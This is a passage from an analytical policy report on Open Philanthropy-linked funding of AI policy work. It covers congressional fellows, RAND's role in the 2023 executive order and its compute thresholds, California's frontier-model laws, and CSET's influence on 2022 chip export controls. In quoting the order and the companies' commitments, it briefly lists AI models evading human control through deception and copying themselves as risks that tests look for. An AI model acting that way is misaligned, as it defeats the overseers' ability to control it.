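The OpenAI links show that Moskovitz and Altman knew each other and had done business, but none of them would have made Moskovitz richer if Congress had passed a law that OpenAI liked. The Anthropic investment, however, is a financial interest. Karnofsky had also once shared a home with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, so the two organisations were close socially.

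Moskovitz said he had invested in Anthropic for the same reason he gave money away, to make advanced AI safer. His pledge removes most of the concern about personal enrichment, but a conflict remains because if Anthropic did well, he would have more to spend on the causes he believes in, including AI policy. Muehlhauser's position was awkward even without any shares, because he led the funder's AI policy grantmaking while serving as a director of an AI company, and a director is supposed to look after the company.

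Stretton argued that fellows should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects in which their backers stand to gain, and that they should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. The second rule would be very strict, because hardly anyone pays for AI fellows without caring about AI policy, just as few people endow health fellowships without caring about health. TechCongress comes closest to meeting it. By late 2023 it had stopped taking corporate money and recruited people with a general interest in technology, and its founder, Travis Moore, considered it "a red flag" when an applicant wanted to work only on AI.

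David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about concealment. He thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask where they came from, and compared it to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC placing foreign policy experts through a foundation that seemed independent. This accusation is weak when applied to the early programme, because the fellowship carried Open Philanthropy's name until Horizon took it over, and Open Philanthropy published a grant record for the 2022 class that named the fellows and their hosts. Open Philanthropy paid some fellows and hosts directly, so that money does not appear in Horizon's 2022 accounts. Skaggs proposed full disclosure as a remedy, which is harder to dispute.

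### Companies were paying for fellows too

*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, December 2023) reported a much more direct conflict. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35 per cent of the funding for six new AI fellows whom the AAAS placed in the Senate.

The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised its chief executive and also advised OpenAI. At a dinner in July, he told the head of the AAAS that Congress would have no specialists until the next class of fellows arrived in September 2024. He then wrote to friends at the companies, many of whom led those companies. The fellows were at work by October. Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative, and the AAAS said that no company had influence over who was chosen as a fellow or where the fellows were placed.

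Horizon contributed $150,000 from what Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds". Two of the Senate offices that took these fellows already had Horizon fellows. Anyone who attributes those offices' positions on AI to Open Philanthropy's money therefore has to rule out the companies' money as well, and not all of the companies wanted what Open Philanthropy wanted.

Stretton asked whether people would accept Bank of America or Chase paying for staff on the Banking Committee. The comparison fits the AAAS fellows well, because the companies funding them stood to gain or lose directly from the bills in question. It fits Horizon's fellows less well, since the nearest equivalent would be a charity whose main donor owned shares in one bank and had promised to give away the profits.

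### What would show that a fellow served the funder

Bordelon did not report that Open Philanthropy had asked a fellow for a particular clause, or had refused a second term to someone who had been no use to it. He also did not report that a fellow had sent it drafts that the host office had not released, or had pressed for something that the senator opposed. Any of these things might happen if a fellow were working for Open Philanthropy instead of the host office.

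The reporter relied on job descriptions and the offices' own answers. One senator's spokesperson said the office's Horizon fellow had little to do with AI and worked mostly on biotechnology. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds semiconductor manufacturing and research. Others said senior staff supervised the fellows. These answers are self-serving, since no office would admit that a donor was directing its staff, but they are specific enough for a colleague to dispute.

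Senator Blumenthal's office was the most promising place to look for a conflict of interest, because its fellow came from OpenAI, whose chief executive wanted licensing, and the senator was preparing a licensing plan. His spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on it. Offices seldom discuss who drafts what, so the refusal is hardly evidence either way. In 2025, Senator Jim Banks's office likewise did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether its Horizon fellow had helped shape a chip export bill.

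Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so reporters cannot use it to get the emails that might settle such cases. The lack of proof is therefore only modest evidence that the fellows were independent.

If a senator already worries about advanced AI and takes a fellow who shares that worry, the fellow can write a memo that both serves the senator and pleases the funder, without any instruction or disloyalty. Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory predicts that most influence will take this form, and a search for divided loyalties would miss it. The early selection criteria are better evidence of this kind of influence than any emails Bordelon could have found from a fellow.

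### Whether the network crowded out present harms

Deborah Raji called the focus on speculative dangers "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She thought it would lead to the wrong policies, and that groups concerned with bias and privacy could not compete with a better-funded network with a single outlook. In late September 2023, several of those groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen, held their own briefing on Capitol Hill, which Senator Cory Booker attended.

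Tessa Baker of CSET pointed out that some of its researchers emphasised AI's existing harms. Her point and RAND's reply that analysts can discuss both are about what think tanks study, whereas Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian were mainly worried about what Congress has time for.

The best evidence for their view comes from Representative Ted Lieu. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a longer Politico article from the end of 2023, he described being lobbied about existential threats while "very few" people asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. He thought the people warning of catastrophe were sincere, but he was not sure they were right. His account is direct evidence of an imbalance in what lobbyists brought him, though it doesn't show that Congress dropped anything as a result, and he seems to have disliked the imbalance.

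In the same article, the biosecurity researcher Nancy Connell made a more serious allegation, that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pressed researchers to present their subjects as catastrophic to win more Open Philanthropy grants. If she is right, the money changed what researchers studied without the funder having to ask. The centre denied that its work was directed at existential threats and said that its interest in large-scale biological dangers long predated its first Open Philanthropy grant, in 2016. Two other biosecurity researchers in the article would speak only anonymously because they feared losing EA-linked funding. Their fear suggests that the funder's size discouraged open criticism, though it doesn't show that their criticism was right.

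Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that people had also called its work on pandemics speculative before Covid. He acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement" about AI and said the arguments should be weighed rather than dismissed. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, an ally of the movement, said Washington could deal with both kinds of risk. But he also called questions about racial bias in facial recognition a "major distraction", which is roughly the attitude Raji feared.

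To test the claim properly, someone would have to count hearings, bills and staff time on bias, privacy and copyright before and after the fellows arrived, and compare offices that had fellows with similar ones that didn't. Neither article attempts this. An increase in attention to catastrophic risk is easy to explain without the network, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and a number of AI company figures then signed a public warning about extinction. (The Center for AI Safety, which organised the letter, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, so even that explanation is not wholly independent of the funder.)

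How much diversion would matter depends on how real the catastrophic risks are. In 2023 Raji dismissed a study of AI and bioweapons, saying people could find the same information with Google. That objection is much weaker now. RAND says its own more recent tests show that AI models are getting closer to synthesising pathogens unaided.

### Who would gain from licensing

Raji also argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench the existing leaders. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden "companies that already have vast resources, like OpenAI and Anthropic". Start-ups and independent researchers would gain, Levine said, because their systems would be less dangerous and need no licence.

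They are talking about different competitors. Suppose the law covers only companies that spend more than $100 million on training a model, and a licence costs $10 million in lawyers, testing and security. A start-up that spends $5 million pays nothing, as Levine predicted. A leading company that spends $2 billion pays 0.5 per cent of its budget. But a challenger that has just raised $120 million pays more than 8 per cent of that money, and may have to wait for an official's approval while the leaders keep selling. This kind of licensing would therefore help companies that stay small, but it would also protect the leaders from small companies that grow.

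Senators could write a licensing law that mostly fits Levine's description or one that mostly fits Raji's, depending on details such as the threshold, whether it rises over time, and how much discretion officials have to refuse a licence. Alstott's stated aim of constraining proliferation is closer to Raji's description, since it implies that fewer organisations would have advanced systems. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico that many in the movement think a small number of closely watched companies is safer. People with that view could support a more concentrated industry without expecting to profit from it.

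The companies' positions on licensing are some evidence about motive. Altman supported it, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, so if the network was promoting licensing to protect his investment, it was promoting a policy that one of the company's founders opposed. Clark might have said something different in private, or misjudged his company's interests. But the simpler explanation is that Alstott, Matheny and Scharre supported licensing because they thought it would make AI safer.

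This is a better answer to the accusation of self-dealing than to Raji's criticism, because even a sincere proposal can entrench a monopoly, and lawmakers have to judge the law by its effects.

### The comparison with Eric Schmidt

Venkatasubramanian said that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook" as Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Politico had investigated Schmidt's influence on the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in March 2022. More than a dozen of the office's employees had been his associates, and his charity had indirectly paid two of them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's summary, *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden’s Science and Technology Office*. Winters (2022) wrote in *Playing Both Sides*, for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that one of the two was Marc Aidinoff, who later became the office's chief of staff.

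Schmidt's money also reached the government through the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that was paying more than two dozen officials in the Biden administration by the end of 2022. His charity provided less than 30 per cent of the fund that paid them. The White House denied that either Schmidt or the federation influenced policy, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks advocacy groups. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, asked the science office for records about the staff.

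Both donors paid through a nonprofit that had no obvious financial interest in the work. The conflict-of-interest rules mainly concern the interests of the organization that officially pays.

The evidence against Schmidt was considerably stronger, though. Politico had emails from inside the office, and the office's former general counsel described "significant" ethical concerns about attempts to have Schmidt's foundation pay for staff. White House lawyers urged one employee to leave a fellowship that Schmidt funded. Nobody has reported a similar warning about a Horizon fellow. Schmidt also had more to gain. *Working the Refs*, a report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, describes his heavy investments in AI and biotechnology companies that stood to benefit from government decisions. Open Philanthropy's clearest financial tie was one investment whose returns Moskovitz had promised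 to give away.

Open Philanthropy paid for a larger share of its programme than Schmidt, who was one of several donors to the federation's fund. It paid for the first class of fellows and helped set the criteria for choosing them. Schmidt's case is the better example of a financial conflict, while Open Philanthropy's better shows a donor helping to decide what kind of person enters government.

### What has changed, and what the public can see in 2026

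Several of the ties in Bordelon's articles have ended. Matheny left Anthropic's trust in December 2023, and Muehlhauser left the company's board in 2024. Karnofsky, however, left Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic's staff. Anthropic was two years old in 2023 and is now one of the largest AI companies, so any stake that Moskovitz or his foundation still holds would be worth far more. That makes Stretton's question about the stake more important now than when he asked it.

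Horizon now has other donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy named two early ones, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. According to the fundraising website fundsforNGOs, Horizon states that it takes no corporate or government money. This policy excludes donations from OpenAI but not from people who own OpenAI shares.

In one respect, the public can see less than it could in 2022, when a single web page linked Open Philanthropy's money to each fellow and host. A Senate form for a Horizon fellow only has to name Horizon, and the House still has no such form. Donor-advised funds also seem to hide the source of most of Horizon's 2024 income.

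Other ways of reaching congressional staff are no more transparent. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) describes IFC, a group founded in December 2024 that takes aides on trips to hear about AI policy, with stays at hotels such as a five-star Marriott in London. Sludge found that 12 of the 15 members of IFC's advisory body were current or recent corporate lobbyists, at least six of them for AI companies such as OpenAI. IFC publishes little about what the aides hear.

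The Senate could meet Skaggs's standard for fellows with little effort. Its form already asks who pays the fellow, and it could also ask for the name of anyone who supplied more than, say, a tenth of the sponsor's income. To work, the rule would have to cover gifts made through donor-advised funds, where the sponsor often knows who the donor is even though the tax filings don't name them.

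## RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI: comparing proposals with the text

RAND's advice on the 2023 executive order left more public documents than the work of fellows in congressional offices usually does. Two of RAND's senior people published proposals as testimony in the months before President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, so readers can compare them with the final text. The order covered far more than RAND's subjects. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 tasks for over 50 federal bodies. RAND's known contribution was mainly to section 4, on safety and security.

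### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and is, or could easily become, very good at tasks that seriously threaten security. Its examples are helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

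A company had to describe its current and planned training, say who held the finished model, and explain how it protected both from theft. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report where it was and how powerful it was. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model.

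The order set provisional compute thresholds for Commerce to use until the department set its own. A model met the threshold if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster met the threshold if it was in a single data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

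A cluster at exactly that limit would need 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical top speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent of that speed. At the slower speed, it would pass the biological threshold in about 40 minutes. It would contain roughly 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, depending on the numerical precision. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million.

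When Biden signed the order, no known model exceeded its general threshold of 10^26 operations. In February 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* found that one model appeared to exceed the biological threshold and none exceeded the general one. By July 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, nobody had officially reported a model above 10^26. The duty to report planned training still mattered because, before the order, only the companies knew the details of their largest training runs.

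Another part of section 4.2 covered cloud computing and relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train a large model. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their foreign customers' identities.

### RAND's part in the drafting

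In December 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*, which drew on a recording of an internal RAND meeting. Senator Ted Cruz later summarised the story in a letter to RAND, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. According to his summary, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, acknowledged a few days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Cruz also wrote that Jeff Alstott and others at RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4.

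RAND's spokesman described its work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) also quotes him as saying that RAND does research and shares it with policymakers. The article itself says that RAND helped draft "the final documents", but neither RAND's account nor Cruz's summary of Politico supports that claim.

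Politico's account and RAND's are compatible, because two pages of suggested legal wording emailed to the White House are both a written draft and an initial recommendation. Neither account shows how much of the wording survived, which is the important question. But RAND was clearly heard, and at a level that no reporter has shown for any Horizon fellow.

### Cruz's claim about the six recommendations

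In a letter of 13 September 2024, Cruz argued that RAND had an "outsized role" in the order. His textual evidence was that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" a senior RAND official had given Congress. The official was Alstott, who testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. In a footnote, Cruz invited readers to compare the testimony with the order, but he did not say which parts of the order match which recommendation.

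The six recommendations below come from Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Large clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced AI chips) must be reported, have adequate cybersecurity, and check who is doing very large computations on them | Required reports, at a higher threshold; asked for rules on foreign cloud customers only; set no security standard for clusters | Close on reporting, partial on customers, absent on security |
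| 2. Developers of models above a threshold such as 10^26 operations must protect them from theft | Used the same threshold, but developers only had to describe their protections | Partial |
| 3. Independent assessors must review these models before, during and after training, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers reported the results of tests; nobody could hold a model back | Absent, apart from the testing |
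| 4. A safe harbour in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | No general safe harbour; created an advisory board on AI safety and security | Absent |
| 5. Sellers of made-to-order DNA, and of machines that make it, must check their customers | Asked for a screening framework that included customers, enforced through federal research funding | Partial |
| 6. Sellers must screen synthetic genetic material above a certain length (for example, 50 base pairs) for dangerous sequences | The same framework covered dangerous sequences; the order set no length | Partial |

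The order covers the subjects of at least five of the six recommendations, so Cruz was nearly right if that is all he meant by "captures", but it adopts none of them in full. On DNA, for example, Alstott wanted legal requirements for every supplier. Section 4.4 instead told agencies that fund biological research to make their grantees buy from suppliers that followed the framework, so a company selling only to private customers could ignore the framework.

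The third recommendation, for safety reviews, is the most important and the one from which the order differs most. The White House adopted the idea of testing but left out the power to stop a company from proceeding. Alstott compared his proposed reviews to those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which must be satisfied before a company can launch a rocket. Under his proposal, an AI company might have had to wait in the same way, which is close to the licensing he had promoted privately in April.

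The order may have left out licensing because the president lacked the authority to impose it. A president can use the Defense Production Act to ask companies questions, but a licensing system for AI would almost certainly need a new law. Alstott was addressing senators, who could write one. Some of the differences between his testimony and the order could therefore reflect the different powers of Congress and the president, rather than what the White House thought of his ideas.

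Cruz's other descriptions of section 4 are less accurate. He called it a plan "to control speech", but most of section 4.2 is about computers, security and weapons. The part closest to speech is a request for test results on the use of software to influence events. He also wrote that officials could monitor every company considering developing an AI model, but the thresholds excluded all but a handful.

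The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists five questions from Senator Cruz's letter to RAND. The first asked RAND to explain its role in the drafting in detail, and another asked for a list of meetings. It is unclear whether RAND replied. Cruz was in the minority and had little power to compel a reply. Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, and the order was revoked less than three weeks later.

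### Matheny's testimony is a closer match

Cruz would have had a better case if he had instead cited RAND's president, Matheny. On 22 June 2023 Matheny told a House committee that the government should make companies report large clusters, large training runs and large trained models. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023) gives an example threshold for each.

| | Matheny, June 2023 | Alstott, September 2023 | The order, October 2023 |
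|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological data |
| Cluster | Over 1,000 AI chips | Over 10,000 advanced AI chips | 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips |
| Size of model | Over 100 billion parameters | None | At least tens of billions of parameters |
| Main duty on developers | Report | Keep models secure and submit to independent assessment | Report |

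Matheny's plan, public four months before the order, has the same basic design as section 4.2. The plan also included security requirements and identity checks for customers, although he wanted to impose those through federal contracts. RAND's thinking had become more specific since March, when *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) only asked senators to consider tracking where powerful computing hardware went and what people used it for.

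The cluster thresholds differ much more than the training thresholds. The order's limit was at least 50 times Matheny's and at least five times Alstott's. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of top speed could perform 10^26 operations in under ten months. Alstott's rule would have covered a cluster only slightly larger, but the order's would not, so the government would have had to rely on the developer to report the model.

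The drafts that RAND sent to the White House are not public, so someone other than Matheny or Alstott may have chosen the cluster threshold and the networking speed, or RAND may have privately suggested different figures.

### Where else the ideas could have come from

The White House had been negotiating with AI companies since the spring of 2023. On 21 July seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to test new models before release, share information about risks and guard unreleased models against theft. The tests would check whether a model lowered the barriers to making biological weapons, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself.

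The order's list of tests has the same three items as the companies' commitments, and some of the wording is very similar. Alstott's testimony recommends red-team tests but does not list what they should look for, so the commitments are a better match for this part of section 4.2. The White House also said in July, two months before Alstott testified, that it was already preparing an executive order.

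The commitments did not include a compute threshold, but others were publishing the idea. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) cites a proposal for a national registry of large AI models by Gillian Hadfield and colleagues, which the Carnegie Endowment published on 12 July 2023. It also cites a paper by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on customer checks for cloud computing, which came out ten days before Biden signed the order, probably too late to shape the text. *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) has an appendix on how a law could define the most advanced models. Matheny had testified before any of these came out, though experts usually discuss such proposals for months before publishing them.

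Another think tank's proposals also resemble the order. In August 2023, the Center for American Progress (2023) called for an immediate executive order that would, among other things, create a White House council on AI. Biden's order created one. If Cruz's method were enough to establish influence, it would also show that the Center for American Progress influenced that part of the order.

White House staff also had their own ideas. Ben Buchanan, the special adviser on AI, had been writing about AI policy at Harvard before CSET existed. In December 2024 he discussed the order at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. According to the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he said the order touched on health care, hiring and housing, and on national security "but not a ton". People in this small field have many ways of picking up one another's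 ideas. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Buchanan at CSIS, had met him at Harvard in about 2016. Allen was also a witness at Alstott's hearing, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023).

Buchanan is an imperfect example of a source independent of RAND, however, because Matheny had hired him while at the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites released government records showing that Matheny brought him in from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to help craft AI policy. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university every month, so CSET's donors did not fund his White House work. Buchanan told the newspaper that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

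Matheny had left for RAND more than a year before Biden signed the order. But if Buchanan would have written something like section 4.2 without RAND's help, Matheny's earlier decision to hire him may have mattered more than anything RAND sent in 2023. Buchanan was already a strong candidate, though, and might have reached the White House without Matheny.

### From a matching text to a changed policy

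There is fairly good evidence that the White House adopted some of RAND's ideas, but much less about what the order would have contained without RAND.

The 10^26 threshold itself is weak evidence of RAND's influence, because someone who wanted a round figure just beyond the largest models of 2023 could easily have picked it without reading RAND's work. Alstott described it as several times more than any existing system had used.

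Some made-up probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose that, before reading the order, one thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the White House took its training threshold from RAND. Suppose also that the order was certain to contain 10^26 if it did, and had a 40 per cent chance of containing the same number if it did not. Finding 10^26 in the order then raises the probability that it came from RAND to about 71 per cent.

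The probability that RAND changed the threshold is lower, at about 43 per cent. This assumes a 71 per cent chance that the White House took the figure from RAND and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance that it would not have reached the same figure otherwise.

Testimony may also match the order without having influenced it, even though it came first. If Alstott was already sending drafts to the White House by September, he may have told the Senate about ideas that officials had accepted weeks before. The testimony and the order would then both reflect the same private work. This is less likely for Matheny's June testimony, but RAND could have been advising officials by then too.

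How much the threshold mattered depends on what the order would otherwise have said. At 10^25 operations, the level the European Union later chose for the strictest duties in its AI Act, the American order would have covered some models that already existed. At 3 × 10^26, it would have covered none for a while, much as it did at 10^26. If the order would otherwise have had no reporting duty, RAND's influence was much greater, but the companies' commitments and Buchanan's own interests make that the least likely of the three alternatives.

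Dated drafts would settle much of this. RAND would have a strong claim to the provision if an early White House draft had no threshold and a later one contained a paragraph from Alstott, but not if the threshold was there before RAND sent anything. The public cannot request presidential records until five years after an administration ends, so the Biden White House's drafts will stay closed until at least January 2030, and officials can keep confidential advice closed for longer.

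### Fifteen months in force

The order gave Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duty, using the provisional thresholds. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reports that agencies completed on schedule every task due by the order's first anniversary. This is the administration's assessment of its own work, and because it counts tasks, it gives a new advisory board the same weight as the reporting duty.

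On 11 September 2024, two days before Cruz wrote to RAND, Commerce proposed a permanent rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have added the reporting duty to the bureau's existing regulations on industry surveys. Companies would have reported every quarter and answered follow-up questions, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

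Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends thresholds because developers can estimate computation before they train a model and regulators can check it afterwards, but it accepts that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. It cites research finding that better algorithms effectively double a developer's computation every nine months. At that rate, a company could match a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 6 × 10^24 three years later, and would not have to report it. Developers had also been increasing the computation they used four- to fivefold a year, so the largest companies would soon exceed the threshold routinely.

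Commerce never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled many of Biden's orders at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order correctly, but some accounts, including *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later.

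*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also argues that the 2023 order proved the government could administer this kind of reporting. That seems overstated, since the system had no final rule and, as of July 2024, no officially reported model above its main threshold.

Some of the 2023 order's ideas returned in 2026 under President Trump, who had revoked it. In May, Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) that the White House and the leading AI companies were working on an agreement about the most capable models, which had quickly become more powerful. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, expands voluntary national security oversight of "covered frontier models" but does not require licensing. The Congressional Research Service finds some of its tasks similar to those of the 2023 order.

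The 2026 order is modest evidence that the US government would eventually have wanted information about the most advanced models regardless of who advised it. The order followed three years of argument that RAND and others had helped to start, and its oversight is voluntary, so the evidence is not strong.

### The same threshold in California

The 10^26 threshold has lasted longer in state law. State Senator Scott Wiener used it in SB 1047, a California bill introduced in February 2024 that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. The bill would also have treated a model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a new model with its own duties, in order to cover companies that modify existing models. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

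Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California almost certainly copied its definition from the 2023 order or a text based on it. Matheny and Alstott had both written just "operations", but the order and both California bills use the clumsier phrase "integer or floating-point operations". Three sets of drafters are unlikely to have chosen that phrase independently.

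No direct link between RAND and either California bill appears to be documented. Advocacy groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, sponsored SB 1047, and SB 53 drew on a report by experts Newsom appointed after he vetoed SB 1047. If RAND supplied the threshold in the 2023 order, it also indirectly supplied California's. But Wiener's staff needed a definition that companies already understood, and they would probably have copied the federal one whatever its number.

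## Semiconductor export controls: tracing the part played by CSET and its former staff

When the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China in October 2022, former CSET staff were already working in the White House, whereas RAND advised on the 2023 executive order from outside. Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan both handled technology at the National Security Council, and Khan had earlier published detailed plans for export controls on the chip industry. The chip rule is therefore a promising case for anyone who believes Open Philanthropy's network changed policy. That claim is also fairly easy to check here, because CSET's recommendations and the rule are public.

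### What the rule restricted

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule on 7 October 2022. It required a licence to send certain chips, machines and services to China. Commerce announced that it would normally refuse one, so most of the controls were bans in practice.

According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, the rule covered chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip until that autumn, barely met both thresholds. Connection speed matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Powerful video game chips lack such fast connections, so Chinese customers could still buy them.

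Factories outside the United States make most of these chips, so a ban on American exports alone would have achieved little. Commerce therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. Rasser and Wolf (2022) point out in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that every chip factory uses some American equipment. This meant the controls reached every such chip in the world. They also stopped foreign factories from making AI chips of this power for Chinese designers.

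The equipment controls targeted factories in China that make advanced chips. The industry labels chip generations in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. The rule covered processors at 16 or 14 nm and below, along with advanced memory chips. Factories that made older chips, such as those in washing machines or airbags, could keep operating. The Commerce Department would by default refuse licences for advanced factories owned by Chinese companies, but would decide case by case for those owned by companies from allied countries.

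American citizens and companies also needed a licence to help an advanced Chinese factory, for example by repairing its machines. American suppliers could no longer freely sell parts to Chinese companies trying to build their own chipmaking machines. Other provisions tightened controls on supercomputers and on 28 Chinese organisations that Commerce had already restricted.

### Why the machines give so much leverage

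*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), by Khan and his CSET colleague Carrick Flynn, makes the case for controlling equipment. They wrote that a leading chip factory cost more than $10 billion to build and that equipment could account for up to 80 per cent of that. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had over 90 per cent of the world market for this equipment, and China had about 2 per cent. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips.

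The machines also break down, and their makers often have to keep engineers at the factory. A supplier therefore keeps some power over a customer long after the sale.

Khan and Flynn thought that withholding chipmaking machines would cost the sellers little in the long run. If China cannot build a factory, the world still needs the chips, so another company builds the factory in Taiwan or the United States and buys much the same machines. Withholding chips is riskier, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia may buy from a Chinese chip designer instead, giving that designer money to improve.

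They therefore recommended that the United States and its allies withhold the machines but keep selling chips for peaceful commercial use. China would stay dependent on imported chips, and the sellers could refuse to supply its army or surveillance agencies. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, added that private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while the Chinese state spent about $15 billion a year subsidising its own industry. Continued trade would therefore support foreign chipmakers far more than the subsidies supported Chinese ones.

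### The papers, the posts and the rule

| Date | CSET and its staff, past and present | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | Commerce restricts sales to the telecommunications company Huawei; the Dutch government declines to renew ASML's licence to send its best machine to China |
| February 2020 | Flynn publishes advice on export controls for AI | |
| April 2020 | Khan and Flynn propose denying China chipmaking equipment | |
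| August 2020 | | Commerce widens its controls on foreign-made chips for Huawei |
| September 2020 | Jason Matheny urges joint equipment controls before a House committee | |
| December 2020 | | Commerce restricts sales to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker |
| January 2021 | Khan publishes a full set of options | The new Biden administration starts talking to the Netherlands and Japan about equipment |
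| March–April 2021 | Khan testifies to the Senate, then joins the National Security Council | |
| March–August 2022 | CSET advises against unilateral equipment controls | |
| July 2022 | Matheny leaves the White House for RAND | Commerce announces a review of its controls on China |
| August 2022 | | Commerce tells Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China without a licence |
| September 2022 | Chhabra explains the administration's approach at Brookings | Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, signals the change in a speech |
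| 7 October 2022 | | Commerce issues the rule |

Jacob Davis cited several of these steps, including the testimony and Khan's move, in Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023). Davis concluded that longtermists, many of whom are effective altruists, had "exerted a strong influence" over the rule. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (February 2024) made a stronger claim, describing the controls as showing every sign of careful direction.

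The dates are consistent with Davis's account, but also with others. On two important points, the government acted before CSET published anything. Khan and Flynn praised the Dutch decision on ASML, which came before their paper, as "a commendable start to our suggested approach". Reuters later reported that the Trump administration had pressed the Dutch hard to make that decision. Khan also cited the 2020 Huawei controls as evidence that the United States could restrict foreign-made chips on its own, so CSET was partly learning from the Commerce Department.

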